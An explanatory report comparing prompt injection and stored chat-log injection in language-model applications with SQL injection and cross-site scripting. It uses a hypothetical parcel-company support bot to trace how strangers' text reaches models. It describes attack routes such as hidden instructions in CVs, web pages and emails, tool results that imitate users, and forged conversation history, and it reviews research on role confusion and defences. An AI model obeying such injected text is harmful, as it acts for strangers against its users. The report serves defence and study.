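# Prompt injection and chat-log injection in applications built on language models, compared with SQL and script injection

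## How a language model application builds its prompt, and where strangers' text gets in

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker writes text that reaches the model, and the model follows it as if it came from the software's developer or user. The text may arrive in a chat message, an email, a web page or a document. The harm depends on what the software can do. An attack that makes a translation app write like a pirate is a nuisance, but an attack on an assistant with access to a mailbox can send the user's emails to a stranger. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the security foundation OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks to language model applications in August 2026, for the third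 year running, although the number of recorded incidents is fairly low.

In chat-log injection, the record of a conversation carries the attack. These records remain after the conversation ends, and staff open them, other models summarise them, and search tools index them. The word "injection" comes from older attacks on websites, especially SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as part of a command. How closely chat-log injection resembles those attacks depends on how an application assembles the text the model reads.

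### What the model receives

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token into a number, so the input becomes what the developer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection* (2025), calls "literally a list of integers". The context is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Its maximum size is called the context window, and OpenAI counts the model's output as well as the input against it. The line a chatbot user has just typed is usually a small part of the prompt, though users tend to think of it as the whole. Paterson's *"Disregard that!" attacks* gives the example of a coding assistant, whose context includes the code, a file of style instructions and perhaps some documentation the assistant has looked up.

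Chat applications arrange the context as a list of messages, each with a role that labels the party it comes from. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a software library that runs language models, lists the common roles: "system" for directions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. Many applications also use a "tool" role for results from other software. The system message usually comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt.

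Before the model runs, a template turns this list into one sequence, with special tokens to mark where messages start or end. These markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes such models perform drastically worse. With many models, the sequence has to end with a marker that opens an assistant message. If the developer leaves it out, the model may extend the user's message instead of answering it, because the model is still only continuing a text.

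The rest of the context comes from wherever the developer chooses. Retrieval adds documents: the application searches a store for passages relevant to the user's question, then joins those passages and the question into a single prompt. Many of these searches rank passages by closeness of meaning, and such a search always returns something, even if the best match is poor. Willison describes an example from June 2024, involving a demonstration chatbot whose builder had loaded the documentation for one of Willison's own programs. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered in the character of a gerbil, because the closest match in the store was a release note with a sample command for making a model play one. Nobody had attacked the chatbot; the model had followed a harmless example that retrieval added to its context.

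Tools bring in text too. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, and the application adds the result to the context. Paterson imagines a phone company whose support bot has tools for looking up customers, sending text messages and setting account balances. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools over several steps, so its context fills up with material that nobody typed into the chat. Text also comes from memory, the notes that an application keeps about a user or a task and loads into later sessions.

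### The application keeps the conversation

The model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the application sends the full conversation every time. OpenAI also treats each request for text as independent. So when a customer sends a fifth message, the request contains the system prompt, the four earlier messages and their replies, and the new message, and the next answer depends on all of it.

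*How Chat Memory Manipulation Can Ruin Your AI System*, Brian Vermeer's Foojay article for Java developers, calls a chatbot's memory an illusion. The developer usually saves both sides of the conversation, for instance in a database, and sends them to the model with each request. When the saved messages approach the token limit, the developer's code drops older ones or replaces them with a summary.

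OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer to store the conversation history for the developer. OpenAI can store a conversation, including its tool calls and tool outputs, as an object that an application can resume in another session or on another device. It keeps single responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit on stored conversations. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, expire five minutes after the last request. With both services, the earlier text still goes to the model. OpenAI bills for all the previous input tokens in a chain of responses, even when the application sends only a reference to the last one.

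The conversation history doesn't have to be true, either. Anthropic states in its documentation that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude and that developers can supply their own. This is useful, but the model has no memory to check the history against, so anyone who can write to the history can decide what the model supposedly said.

### A parcel company's support desk

A hypothetical parcel company has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about deliveries and can look up parcels and issue small refunds. A customer, Marta, writes that her parcel never came. The application places her message after the system prompt, adds a passage from an earlier case that looks similar and the result of a tracking lookup, and sends everything to the model. It then saves her message and the bot's reply in a database.

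On Tuesday the complaint reaches Owen on the support desk. He opens the ticket in his browser and asks a second assistant to read the saved chat and summarize it. This assistant has wider powers than the bot because Owen's job includes changing addresses and approving large refunds. Once he closes the case, another program adds the chat to the index that the bot searches. A week later, part of what Marta wrote may appear in the bot's context during a conversation with someone else.

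Marta's chat box is the most visible way for text to enter the prompt, but there are others. The tracking lookup returns a delivery note written by the shop that sent the parcel. Marta may also attach an email from that shop, which is neither the company nor its customer. Paterson says that untrusted material of any kind is dangerous, and that an application that takes no messages from untrusted users is still exposed if it reads their documents.

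| Moment | Strangers' words involved | What or who reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Marta sends a message | Her message and any attachment | The bot's model |
| The bot looks up the parcel | The shop's delivery note | The bot's model, as a tool result |
| The bot searches past cases | Other customers' chats | The bot's model |
| The application saves the chat | Marta's side of the transcript, and anything the bot repeated | The database |
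| Owen opens the ticket | The same transcript | Owen's browser, and Owen |
| Owen asks for a summary | The same transcript | The staff assistant's model, then Owen |
| The bot keeps a note about Marta | Her words, as the bot condensed them | The bot's model, in her later sessions |
| The index takes in the closed case | The same transcript | The search index, then the bot's model in another customer's session |

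A database executes SQL and a browser executes script, while a model may act on a plain English sentence that would have no effect on either. Injected text can also mislead Owen, even when no tool malfunctions. If a line in the chat leads the assistant to report that a colleague has already agreed to a refund, Owen may pay it himself.

### Direct, indirect and stored injection

The first reports concerned people typing directly to a model. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), by the AI security company Preamble, records that the company wrote privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. The problem became public on 11 September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. A day later,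 Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building prompts by joining their own text to a user's, much as careless programmers had once built database commands. Preamble released its account on 22 September.

The two claims to priority are compatible. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the May report. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* credits Willison with the name and claims the discovery for the company.

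They had found direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model. Its consequences were small at first because the models of 2022 were connected to few other systems. That September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to post absurd replies. This embarrassed the startup but did little harm to anyone else.

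In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks in which someone other than the person prompting the model writes text that the model later reads. They observed that people had mostly attacked their own sessions until then, whereas indirect injection let an attacker with no access to an application reach its users' sessions. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools, test applications of their own and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat was also available as a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the page a user had open. They found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

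Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways such text arrives. An attacker can leave it on a public web page or in a code repository, where a search or an import picks it up, or send it directly, for example by email to someone whose assistant reads the mail. Some attackers get victims to enter the text themselves. One exploit they cite slipped text into whatever a visitor copied from a website, so that it would reach ChatGPT if the visitor pasted it there.

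David C gives a more everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. David C's definition places the fault in the application's design, because developers join their instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two, when current models enforce no such boundary.

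In stored prompt injection, the injected text sits in storage before it reaches a model, often in another person's session. Greshake and colleagues foresaw a version in which an injection causes an assistant to copy it into memory, where it remains after the session ends. The security vendor Invicti, commenting on OWASP's 2026 list, notes that an injection in a memory or document store affects every later interaction that reads from that store.

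The three terms overlap, and the wording of the text doesn't determine which one applies. If Marta's message contains an instruction and the bot obeys it on Monday, that is direct injection. If the bot ignores it and Owen's assistant obeys it on Tuesday, it is a stored injection, and from Owen's side also an indirect one, since he never saw Marta type it. A company that tests only whether its bot obeys customers has tested only one of the several systems that read their messages, and probably the one with the fewest powers.

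An attack counts as prompt injection only if the model takes the attacker's text as an instruction. In August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to download an archive and run code that loaded a hostile file from it. Willison (2026), in *162 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, first treated this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. It had done its ordinary work in an environment that someone had rigged.

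### Jailbreaking, and the term "chat-log injection"

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though many writers use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, typically so that the user can obtain something the model's maker wants it to refuse. Prompt injection targets an application, and Willison's test for it is whether the application joined trusted and untrusted text.

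The difference matters to anyone buying protection. A request to forward the latest sales figures to some address contains nothing that a safety filter would block. It is legitimate if it comes from the mailbox's owner, but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. A detector trained on jailbreaks looks for forbidden content, so it may well let the attack through.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Some chat products put part of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules has jailbroken the product by injection. Jailbreaking techniques can also break defences against injection. Not everyone accepts Willison's distinction between the two. Greshake and colleagues applied "prompt injection" to users who get around content restrictions, and Paterson treats keeping a public video generator from making objectionable clips as the same problem. Willison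 conceded in 2024 that it might be too late to correct the usage. The narrower sense is the useful one for the parcel company, which is concerned with what Marta's text might do to Owen and to other customers.

"Chat-log injection" has no standard definition. Vermeer's article for Foojay uses "chat memory injection" for a closely related attack, in which someone tampers with the stored conversation and the model then acts on exchanges that never took place. This report uses "chat-log injection" more broadly, for any injection carried in a conversation record, whether a model, a browser or a database later acts on it. The term covers forged history, meaning messages that the named speaker never wrote, and also genuine messages, such as a complaint Marta typed herself that contains a line meant for Owen's assistant.

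## How SQL injection and script injection work, and what fixed them

SQL injection, script injection and prompt injection all become possible when a programmer joins fixed text to text from an untrusted source and passes the result to a system that carries out instructions. In SQL and script injection, unlike in prompt injection, anyone who knows the rules of the language can identify the exact character at which the untrusted text becomes part of a command, and the fixes depend on that precision.

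### A surname with an apostrophe

Most databases take their instructions in a language called SQL. Suppose the parcel company's staff can look up a customer by surname. The search program holds the fixed part of a database command and pastes the surname between two single quotation marks, which in SQL show where a piece of text starts and stops. For a customer named Smith, the database receives this:

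```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

The command asks for the phone number of every customer whose surname is Smith. Before the database can run it, a component called a parser splits the line into parts and works out how they fit together under the grammar of SQL. Then someone searches for a customer named O'Reilly:

```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Reilly'
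```

| Surname typed | What the parser finds after the equals sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | The text "Smith" | The Smiths' phone numbers |
| O'Reilly | The text "O", then a stray word, then a quotation mark that opens a new piece of text and never closes it | An error message |

The apostrophe in the name is the same character as a closing quotation mark. The program kept the surname separate until it joined the pieces, but the finished line doesn't show which characters the programmer wrote and which came from the search box.

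This search only fails, but an attacker can keep typing after the apostrophe so that the whole line becomes valid SQL with a different meaning. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a page meant to list only the logged-in user's items. The attacker's input adds a condition that is always true, so the page lists everyone's items. Other inputs can let an attacker change or delete data, log in without the password or, on some databases, run commands on the server. In 2008 attackers used a single input that worked against many different programs to compromise a large number of web servers and make the sites serve malicious code.

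*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) formally defines the attack. A parser arranges a command as a tree, with the whole command at the top, its clauses below and single words and values at the tips. If the input is Smith, one point in the tree has exactly that input beneath it. In an attack there is no such point, because the parser reads some of the input as part of the surrounding command. The paper defines an attack as a finished command that is valid SQL and in which at least one input does not fit under a single point of a kind the programmer permits. The O'Reilly search is therefore a bug but not an attack, because its SQL is invalid and the database can't run it.

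The definition depends on the input's position in the parse tree, not its apparent meaning. Text that reads as an instruction to delete a table can be a command in one part of the tree and data, such as a surname, in another.

### Saved safely, used carelessly

Suppose the company repairs its search page and sign-up form, and Ms O'Reilly registers. The database stores her surname with its apostrophe. A year later, another programmer at the company writes a program that reads each surname from the customer table and pastes it into a new SQL command. The program crashes when it reaches O'Reilly. If an attacker had registered under a carefully written surname, the program would have run the attacker's command with the program's privileges.

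This is second-order SQL injection. The sign-up form handled the name properly. The mistake is in the later program, whose author assumed that anything in the company's own database was safe to paste into a command. Escaping the name at sign-up would not have prevented this. Escaping a character means marking it so that the parser treats it as text, usually by doubling the apostrophe in SQL. The parser drops the extra mark when it reads the command, so the database stores the plain name, which is unprotected the next time a program uses it. MITRE warns that later processes may neglect to escape stored data, and that the developer may have no control over those processes.

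Some applications store pieces of SQL on purpose. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a bug tracker that lets people save search conditions for later use. In such an application, a malicious user could save a destructive command under an innocent label and wait for a colleague to run it. Banning all stored SQL would break the application, so the developer has to specify which forms the saved text may take.

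### Script in a web page

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, exploits the browser's parser. Web pages are written in HTML, in which tags in angle brackets control how the page looks and behaves. Suppose a shop shows customers' reviews on its product pages, and one reviewer puts the tag for bold type around a word. If the shop inserts the review unchanged, the word appears in bold, because the browser can't distinguish the reviewer's tags from the shop's. If the review contained a script tag instead, the browser would run the script as part of the shop's site.

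Such a script runs inside the visitor's logged-in session. According to OWASP's *Injection Flaws*, it can hijack that session, record keystrokes or act in the visitor's name.

In reflected XSS, the site includes the attacker's text in its response to the request that carried it. A typical example is a search page that repeats the search term above the results. The attacker has to get the victim to make the request, usually by following a prepared link. In stored XSS, the site saves the text and serves it to everyone who opens the page, so the attacker needs no link and can reach people with far greater privileges, such as Owen opening a ticket. MITRE lists a third kind, DOM-based XSS, in which a script already on the page inserts the text in the browser. That text may never pass through a check on the server.

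### Forged lines in a log

Programs keep logs, which are running records of events such as failed logins. Many logs are plain text with one event per line, so a line break marks the start of a new entry. If a program copies a username containing a line break into the log, the text after the break looks like a separate entry. A customer can cause this accidentally by pasting a two-line address into the username box. An attacker can use it to fake an event, such as a successful login by somebody else, and mislead an investigator or a program that scans the log for trouble.

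Log injection can also run code. Administrators often read logs in a browser, and a log viewer that inserts entries into its page without escaping them has a stored XSS flaw. A script injected into the log then runs in the browser of an administrator, who is likely to have wide access to the company's systems.

The database, the browser and the log reader all receive text that a program handled as a plain string, and they parse it with a formal grammar in which certain characters mark where one part ends and another begins. Because the grammar is fixed, a programmer can work out in advance how any input will affect the structure of a command. David C counts buffer overflows, in which input overruns the memory set aside for it, as another case of data handled as instructions.

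### Parameterised queries

A parameterised query sends the command and the data separately. The search program first gives the database a command with a placeholder where the surname belongs:

```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The parser reads this line and builds the tree, with one empty slot for a value. The program then supplies the surname, and the database puts it in the slot without parsing it as SQL. The apostrophe in O'Reilly isn't treated as a closing quotation mark, because parsing has already finished. If an attacker types a piece of SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* says that with this method the database distinguishes code from data, whatever the input.

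The protection works the same way every time and does not depend on recognising an attack. An attacker cannot change the parse tree by rephrasing the input. A reviewer can check for the fix by reading the program, without considering every possible input.

Filters offer no such assurance. A rule that accepts only plausible surnames has to allow the apostrophe in O'Reilly, and stripping it would record the wrong name. MITRE calls lists of forbidden inputs "riddled with loopholes". Su and Wassermann show how escaping fails in a page that retrieves stored credit card numbers. The programmer had doubled every apostrophe, but one input was a number, which SQL does not put in quotation marks, so the attacker could inject SQL without using an apostrophe.

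MITRE and OWASP differ somewhat on escaping. MITRE's entry calls proper encoding, escaping and quoting the most effective solution, but later says that escaping by hand won't make an application secure. OWASP strongly discourages escaping and recommends that new applications use parameterised queries, safely written stored procedures (commands kept in the database itself) or a library that writes the queries. MITRE also recommends parameterised queries where they are available, so the disagreement matters mainly for code that can't use them.

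A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, a column name or the keyword that sets the sort order, because the parser needs those to build the query's syntax tree. If a customer can choose how to sort a list, the program should match the choice against a short list and insert a word that the programmer wrote. OWASP considers it a sign of poor design if users' input selects the table. Stored procedures can also reintroduce SQL injection if they assemble commands from strings.

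A parameterised query also doesn't check whether the person asking has a right to the answer. If a page looks up orders by number, a customer may type someone else's order number, which is valid data. OWASP therefore recommends giving each application's database account only the access it needs. For instance, a login page needs to read the table of users but not write to it.

Su and Wassermann showed that software can also detect the attack exactly. Their tool, SQLCheck, marks the beginning and end of each input, whatever its source, and keeps the marks as the program assembles the command. It then parses the result and blocks any command in which a marked input extends beyond its place in the command's structure. In tests on real web applications, it blocked every attack and no legitimate queries, and each check took about three milliseconds. This kind of check is possible because SQL has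 a grammar that commands can be checked against.

### Output encoding and content security policy

A web page has no simple counterpart to the placeholder, since the server usually sends the browser a single stream of HTML. Developers instead use output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes. The left angle bracket, for example, becomes `&lt;`. The browser displays this code as an angle bracket but doesn't treat it as the start of a tag, so the reviewer's bold tag appears on the page as text around the word.

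The correct encoding depends on where in the page the text will go. An apostrophe is harmless in a paragraph, but inside a tag it can end an attribute value enclosed in single quotation marks. Text inside a script must follow JavaScript syntax, and a web address has its own rules. Some addresses make the browser run script and contain none of the characters that HTML encoding replaces, so a program that puts a web address supplied by a user into a link has to check the address's type.

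Many web frameworks now encode text automatically when they build a page. Gaps tend to remain where a developer has switched this off, perhaps to let users format their comments, or has put text somewhere the framework isn't designed to handle. A site that allows some formatting needs a sanitiser, a program that parses the submitted HTML and keeps only the approved tags. Sanitising is more fragile than encoding everything, because the sanitiser has to parse the HTML exactly as the browser will.

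Text should be encoded at the point of output, because each destination needs different treatment. If the parcel company encoded Ms O'Reilly's name for HTML when she registered, her parcel labels might show a code in the middle of her surname, and the stored name would still be unsafe to paste into a database command. For a log, the program can replace line breaks with a visible code, or write entries in a structured format using a library that replaces them.

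Content security policy is a second barrier in case the encoding fails. The server sends the page with rules on which scripts the browser may run. In a strict policy, the server generates a new random value each time it sends the page, and includes it in the policy and in the tags of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts that carry that value. An attacker who saved a script in a review last week couldn't have known the value, so the browser won't run the attacker's script.

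The policy leaves the injected HTML on the page, where it may still display a false notice or a misleading link. The policy is also hard to add to old sites, whose pages often contain many scripts that lack the random value. Developers who don't want to rewrite those scripts may set the policy to allow every script written directly into the page, which lets the attacker's script run as well.

### How common the flaws still are

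David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites". MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) seems to contradict this, ranking cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before.

The ranking draws on CVE records, which are public reports of flaws in particular software products. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) counts 39,080 of them for the year to 1 June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that records of cross-site scripting rose by more than 3,000 from the previous year and records of SQL injection by almost 1,000. It attributes the increases partly to growth in the total number of records and to gaps in the previous year's labelling. The figures show that developers still write these flaws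 into new products, but they don't measure what share of websites has them.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) comes closer to measuring that share, because it counts how many tested applications have a given flaw at least once, using contributed data on more than 2.8 million applications. Injection fell from third place to fifth, and heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* notes that SQL injection is not nearly as widespread as it was in the 1990s and 2000s. Since 2021, OWASP's injection category has also included cross-site scripting. OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent with low impact and SQL injection as infrequent with high impact, which fits David C's account. Injection still has more CVE records than any other category on the list.

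Attackers also use these flaws less than their rank suggests. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Of the records behind MITRE's ranking, the catalogue includes seven cases of cross-site scripting and four of SQL injection, compared with 20 of a related flaw in which input reaches the operating system's command line.

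A parameterised query protects only the command that uses it, and encoding protects only the place where the developer applied it. A company with thousands of database commands has to get each of them right, including those in programs whose developers left long ago. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that, in August 2026, the agency found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue belong to types of flaw that have appeared in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Injection is among the recurring errors the agency names, though not all of these types are forms of injection. CISA places most of the blame on software makers. It attributes the flaws' survival to organisational culture rather than technical difficulty, and wants manufacturers to eliminate whole classes of flaw during development instead of leaving customers to install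 repeated patches.

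## Why a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query

A parameterised query protects a database because the database finishes parsing the SQL before it receives the user's input. The chat models in common use lack this protection because their prompts have no slot whose contents the model can read, quote and summarise but can never follow as instructions.

David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. The article also gives a hardware example, a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by purpose and enforces the tags. A language model, by contrast, only calculates which token is likely to come next, given the text so far. The parcel company's system prompt, the shop's delivery note and Marta's complaint are all part of that text, and the model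 produces a request to issue a refund in the same way as it produces a polite reply.

Developers can try to detect injected text, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or train a model to give the developer's instructions priority. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, gave much the same diagnosis at a conference in June 2026. Fogel said that models process their input as a single token sequence, with no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries inside it.

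The NCSC argument is slightly incomplete. "Next token" describes what a model produces, not what it bases its predictions on. A model could in principle base them on the developer's instructions and never on a stranger's, but nothing in the software forces this.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. For example, a print service might be able to read every file on an office computer. If an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service does. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the employee's own rights first, since every print request includes the name of the person who made it.

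Owen's assistant is a deputy too, because it can approve large refunds and Marta can't. But when the assistant asks the application to run the refund tool, its request depends on the whole context, and nothing attached to the request shows whether Owen's words or Marta's led to it. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make the model harder to confuse and limit the damage, but they can't make confusion impossible. If the model can call tools, developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

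A language model can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email program whose system prompt told the model never to act on requests found in emails. The user wanted a summary, but one email, from a colleague about a team-building event, included a request to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

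Daniel's sentence was an instruction, but he had addressed it to the person reading the email. Nothing in the sentence itself could have shown that the model should not follow it. In SQL, a parser distinguishes commands from data by their position in the parse tree, but a prompt has no parse tree.

### Role labels are learned

Role labels such as "system", "user" and "tool" seem to offer a solution, and they carry more information than the NCSC argument suggests. In modern chat templates, only the application's software can insert the special tokens that mark where a message begins. If anyone else types something that looks like one, the software converts it into ordinary text tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that a model could therefore always identify the correct role by finding the most recent special token and reading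 the role named after it. A very small network with two layers could do this.

Models don't reliably learn to identify the speaker from the labels in a conversation. In ordinary training conversations, the label and the style of the text almost always match, since short requests tend to come from users and blocks of structured data from tools. A model that guesses the speaker from style therefore does about as well in training as one that reads the labels, so training does little to favour reading the labels. The two models behave differently only when the style of a text doesn't match its label. A parser handles that case like any other because it follows a rule that a programmer wrote down.

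Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for role confusion inside the models. They put identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activity. Because the words never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text written in the style of a user's message but labelled as a tool result. In one model, the classifier rated this text 87.6% user and 9.3% tool. The measure also predicted the success rate of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, which rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

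Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the label. Edelman and colleagues found that models also rely on misleading cues in the layout of the text, and that some lean more on layout and others on style. They tested the consequences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents, where each model received malicious requests either from the user or inside a tool result that imitated the user. Across six models, the injected requests succeeded 63% to 104% as often as those from the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the requests from the user and 29.7% of those from the tool, so the true label made almost no difference. The test favoured the attacker, who could place any characters in the tool result, whereas many real tools remove or escape some of them.

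Even a correctly applied role label does not have the same effect in every model. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested a developer's instruction against a conflicting one and varied where the developer's appeared. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer message. When the instruction was in that message and came last, they followed it in about 88% of conflicts, compared with 54–63% when the same words had only a text label. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models mainly followed the order of the messages. Moving the developer's instruction to the end made them more likely to follow it, but they did so in most conflicts in only three of ten configurations. A company that switches from one model to the other may therefore change which instruction is followed, even if the prompt stays the same.

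### Measuring the separation

Before 2024 researchers often blamed prompt injection on poor separation of instructions and data, but they had no agreed measure of it. Zverev and colleagues supplied one. They treat a model *g* as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Given a task *s*, some data *d* and an extra instruction *x*, called the probe, the separation score is

```
sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
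```

The plus sign joins two texts, and *D* measures how much two sets of likely outputs differ. The score compares the model's output when the probe is in the data with its output when the same probe is in the instructions. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving the probe would not change its output.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues built a test from 9,160 examples. In one, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in an assessment of the passage's tone, so its presence shows that the model answered the probe. The practical score is based on the probes that the model answers when they are among the instructions, and is the share of those that it leaves unanswered when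 they are among the data. If a model answers 80 probes among the instructions and 60 of the same 80 among the data, it scores 25%.

The models of that time scored badly when the task was in the system message and the data in the user message, from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5, and Zverev and colleagues suspected that stronger models were better at carrying out the task and the probe together. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped to write the test and still followed hundreds of probes in the data. Further training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also made them less useful, because they answered only 50% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

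These figures are out of date, and even at the time they overstated how often models followed injected instructions. The test put its data in the user message, and makers train chat models to answer requests there. The witness words, such as "murder", are also an imperfect signal. *SecOPD* (2026), which reuses the examples, notes that the word may occur inside a longer one, or that the model may quote the injected instruction without following it.

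### Attempts to build the boundary in

Zverev and colleagues suspected that the real remedy would lie in the model's architecture, and several of them later tested an architectural change. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "refund" has the same embedding whether the developer or Marta wrote it. In *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the application marks which tokens are data, and the model applies a fixed rotation to their embeddings. The model therefore represents the two kinds of text differently from the first layer onwards, and nothing a stranger types can undo the rotation.

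This is the closest thing here to a database placeholder. It raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points on models including Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, compared with ordinary versions given the same training, and the models remained about as useful. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, although the training included no attacks.

The attacks that still worked show that rotating embeddings is not equivalent to using a placeholder. A database never parses the value in a placeholder, whereas a model with rotated embeddings still processes the data together with the instructions, and only its training determines how it treats the difference. The application must also identify in advance which text is data. That is easy for an attached document, but Marta's message is partly a request that the bot should carry out.

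Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no ordinary model can guarantee that it will keep instructions separate from data. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess at which is which, based on the numbers inside the model, is wrong at a rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same numbers and 0 if they produce them equally often. Words such as "you" and "write" occur in both kinds and start with identical embeddings, so some guesses must be wrong. Untrusted text also enters the calculation that leads to tool requests, and no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding the same content.

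The first step is weaker than it looks because Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, an overlap deeper in the model, where the surrounding context has changed the numbers. The special tokens give a model enough context to work out the source of each passage, if it learns to. The point about finite training is stronger, but it rules out only a perfect guarantee. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with the theorem and acceptable to a parcel company. The theorem also does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which ordinary software outside the model decides which tools may run.

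*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) concludes more firmly that the separation can't be enforced inside the model and so must be enforced outside it. The paper compares this with old telephone networks, where callers could forge control tones because the tones shared a channel with voices, until the industry moved the signals to a separate channel. Enforcing the separation outside the model seems to be the right engineering advice for now, but the 2024 measurements the paper cites don't show that no future model could enforce it internally, and ASIDE is some evidence that one could.

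### A one per cent failure rate

A defence without a guarantee has a failure rate, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, *p* is 0.01, and the attacker's chance over 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Keeping it to 1% over 200 attempts would require a defence that lets through only about one attack in 20,000.

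A parameterised query has no such curve, since the two-hundredth attempt meets the same finished parse tree as the first.

One per cent is a realistic order of magnitude. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on three GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, and about 0.05% for direct attacks on one of them. OpenAI measured these rates in its own test environments, and they differ from the chance of a breach in a working product.

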